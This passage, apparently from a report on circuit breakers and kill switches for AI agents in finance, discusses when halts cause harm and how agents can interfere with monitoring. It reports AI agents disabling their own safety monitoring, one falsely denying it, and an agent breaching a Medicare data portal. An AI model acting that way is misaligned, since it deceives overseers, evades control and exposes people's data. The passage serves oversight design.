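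Some members of the Bank of England's consortium suggested a more modest approach, in which firms set predefined circuit breakers for particular high-risk uses. A firm could base each breaker on a number suited to the system, such as money spent for a purchasing agent or records opened for an agent that handles medical files. This is closer to a broker's internal limits than to a market-wide halt, and it has the same weakness, since each firm would judge its own controls. It also doesn't address failures that involve many firms at once, which worry the Bank.

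### When stopping does harm

Other consortium members raised the possibility that using a kill switch to shut down a faulty system could also block payments across the financial system. A five-minute trading halt leaves a share unchanged, but an interruption to payments could cause missed deadlines and delay people's wages.

A halt can also leave an agent's work half done. Suppose an agent at a bank is moving 1,000 customers' accounts to a new system, deleting each old record after copying it. If it is halted after 600 customers, neither system has all the accounts, and staff who restart the wrong one could lose track of the payments made since. Programmers can prevent this by designing the job in advance so that every step is either completed or reversed.

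In an emergency, it may therefore be better to slow or restrict many agents than to stop them completely. Kohli's breaker still allows some trading, and the military proposal leaves surveillance running. During a halt, an agent might likewise be allowed to read information but not to change anything.

### Interference and late notice

The data processors calculate a share's price band on their own computers, so a trading firm can move the price but cannot switch off the band. But an AI agent may work on the same computers as the software that monitors it, and may have permission to change them.

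In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said that the behaviour might be no more than excessive persistence with a task, but that it had no satisfying explanation. A month later, the Bank of England said in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had further illustrated how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them.

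Two cases do not show how common such interference is, but they do mean that designers of a breaker for agents cannot assume its signal is reliable, as designers of a price band mostly can. The natural remedy is to keep the trigger and the power to stop the agent on systems it cannot alter, run by people who don't depend on its account of what it did. Exchanges are separate from traders in this way, but a company that builds, uses and monitors an agent has to create that separation deliberately.

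Even when a halt works, the people affected may not learn what happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable". Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reported that the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June.

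A circuit breaker could have stopped the agent within seconds and still left a delay of about three months before officials knew about the breach. Until then, they could not check which records the agent had reached, close the gap it had used or warn anyone whose data was exposed. When trading in a share pauses, the data processors notify every trading venue almost at once, and Regulation SCI requires an exchange to notify the SEC immediately of a serious fault in its systems. For an agent that can enter other organisations' computers, a duty to tell those organisations promptly about a breach may do more good than a faster circuit breaker.
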